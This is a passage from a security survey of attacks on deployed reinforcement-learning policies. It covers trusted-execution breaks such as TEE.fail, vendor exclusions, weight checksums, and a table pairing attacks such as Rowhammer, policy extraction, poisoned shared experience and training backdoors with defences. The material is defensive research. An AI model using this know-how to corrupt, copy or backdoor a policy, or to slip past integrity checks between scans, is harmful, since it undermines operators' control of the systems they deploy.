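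| TEE.fail | Server's memory slots and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Steals Intel attestation keys and signing keys from an AMD machine |
| EPYC Milan attack | Software only | None | Extracts the secret behind AMD's attestation keys |

None of these attacks targeted a reinforcement learning agent, but a protected policy relies on the same keys and memory encryption.

### What the manufacturers exclude

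Intel considers WireTap and Battering RAM outside the protection its memory encryption promises, and does not plan to list them as vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the newer TEE.fail attack. Intel does say its optional integrity mode can help against attacks like Battering RAM. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise announces no fix, because physical attacks are out of scope.

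The AMD primer lists voltage glitching and opening the chip's package among the excluded attacks. It also describes an awkward division of trust, in which the customer doesn't trust the cloud company as the operator of the software but does trust it not to tamper with the running machine.

The manufacturers leave out attackers such as the untrusted device owner in the ranking by Banerjee and colleagues. That may be reasonable for a guarded data centre, although KU Leuven mentions maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible ways for attackers to gain access. It is much less reasonable for a drone or a roadside cabinet.

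A fix would require new hardware. Intel's earlier chips for personal computers resisted this kind of attack by changing the encryption at every write, but they could protect far less memory. Chuang and colleagues suggest that, until new hardware arrives, customers check where a machine is or accept only listed processors in secure locations. These measures help cloud customers but don't protect a drone that someone else can take apart.

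### Checksums on stored weights

A checksum detects changes to the weights, whatever caused them. The device calculates a short number from all the weights when it loads them, then recalculates it at intervals. If the number changes, the device reloads a clean copy of the weights.

A plain sum of the weights is too weak an integrity check because changes can cancel out. If three integer weights are 5, 3 and 6, their sum is 14. Flipping the lowest bit of the first and last gives 4, 3 and 7, which also add up to 14. With a cryptographic hash, it is practically impossible to find changes that leave the result the same. The device must also keep the correct hash where the attacker can't overwrite it, or use a secret key to calculate it.

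How often the check must run depends on how many bad decisions the operator can accept. A microcontroller can check the whole 340-weight network before every decision. A policy with 3 billion two-byte weights occupies 6 gigabytes, so a device that hashes 2 gigabytes per second would need three seconds for a full check. At 50 decisions per second, the policy would make 150 decisions in that time.

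A device running a large policy could spread out the integrity check by checking one block per decision. With 100 blocks, a drone that acts 50 times a second would check the whole policy every two seconds. A junction controller that acts every five seconds would take more than eight minutes, so it should also check blocks between decisions.

Integrity checks can miss a change that an attacker reverses before the next check. They must also read the same memory as the policy. In an attack like InfRLhammer, a check that follows the corrupted page table would detect the wrong weights, but one that reads the original file would miss them. No check on weights detects altered program code, a glitch during a calculation or a backdoor that was there from the start.

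Online learning makes integrity checking harder because the weights are supposed to change. The device has to calculate a new checksum after every update, and that checksum includes any corrupted values the update wrote. In the junction experiment, a checksum calculated after the glitched updates would have matched the stored value of infinity.

A safer procedure would verify the old weights, calculate the update twice and reject implausible values before storing the result with a new checksum. An agent that learns with a table would do this for one cell per decision, but a training step in a deep network usually changes nearly every weight. The operator could instead train a separate copy, test it and only occasionally replace the working policy. The working policy could then keep a fixed checksum between replacements, but it would adapt more slowly. No published experiment seems to have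 tested weight checksums on a learning agent under attack.

### Which defence fits which attack?

The table matches each attack with the defence that has the best evidence. **Not tested** means no known experiment has tried the defence on a reinforcement learning agent.

| Attack | Best-supported defence | Cost | Remaining gap | Tested on a reinforcement learning agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glitch while the agent learns | Three copies and a vote | Three times the table memory, slower decisions | Crashes, a misread reward | Tabular, real chip |
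| Glitch while the agent acts | Three copies and a vote | Choosing a move takes 2.7 times as long | Some wrong moves, crashes | Tabular, real chip |
| Bit flips in weights | Range check on weights | Under 3% more time | Changes within the normal range | Deep, simulation |
| Redirected page table | Restart, plus a checksum on the weights in use | Short interruption, time for checks | A repeated attack, changes between checks | **Not tested** |
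| Rowhammer from a shared graphics card | ECC and a card with no other tenants | About 6% of memory, up to 10% of speed, higher rent | Crashes, rare silent errors, malicious software on the same machine | **Not tested** |
| Slowing a shared machine | Reserved hardware and a safe fallback | Higher rent, poorer control during fallback | Delays on the network | **Not tested** |
| Voltage changed by software | Manufacturer's lock on the setting | Loss of fine control over power | An attacker who controls the system and overwrites an unprotected policy | **Not tested** |
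| Weights read from power use or radiation | Randomly chosen versions of each layer | Several times the memory, sometimes more time | Some layers still leak | **Not tested** |
| Weights copied from memory | Encrypted storage and a protected processor | 1% to 40% of output in language-model tests | Interposers, stolen attestation keys | **Not tested** |
| Policy copied through queries | Random answers to unrealistic queries | Wrong actions if a real observation looks unrealistic | Attackers who know the realistic inputs | Deep, simulation |
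| Policy copied by watching it | Mixture of several policies | Longer routes | Observers with memory | Tabular, simulation |
| Altered or replayed messages | Authenticated encryption with a counter and timestamp | 0.2 to 0.5 ms per message on desktop computers | False sensors, compromised endpoints, blocked messages | **Not tested** |
| Imitated observations | Bellman Deviation Detection | Long observation period | Brief attacks, agents that plan far ahead | Tabular, simulation |
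| Private habits inferred from actions | Penalty for revealing actions | Less suitable actions | Some information still leaks | Tabular, simulation and a study with 15 people |
| Poisoned shared experience | A larger model that judges each answer | Extra computing, about a quarter of good answers rejected | Correct but overlong answers | Language models trained with reinforcement learning |
| Backdoor from training | Retraining with SHINE or BIRD | Further training | Backdoors introduced through memory faults | Deep, simulation |
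| Malicious circuit in the chip | Trusted manufacturer and inspection of the chip | Expensive, with fewer suppliers | Very small circuits | **Not tested** |
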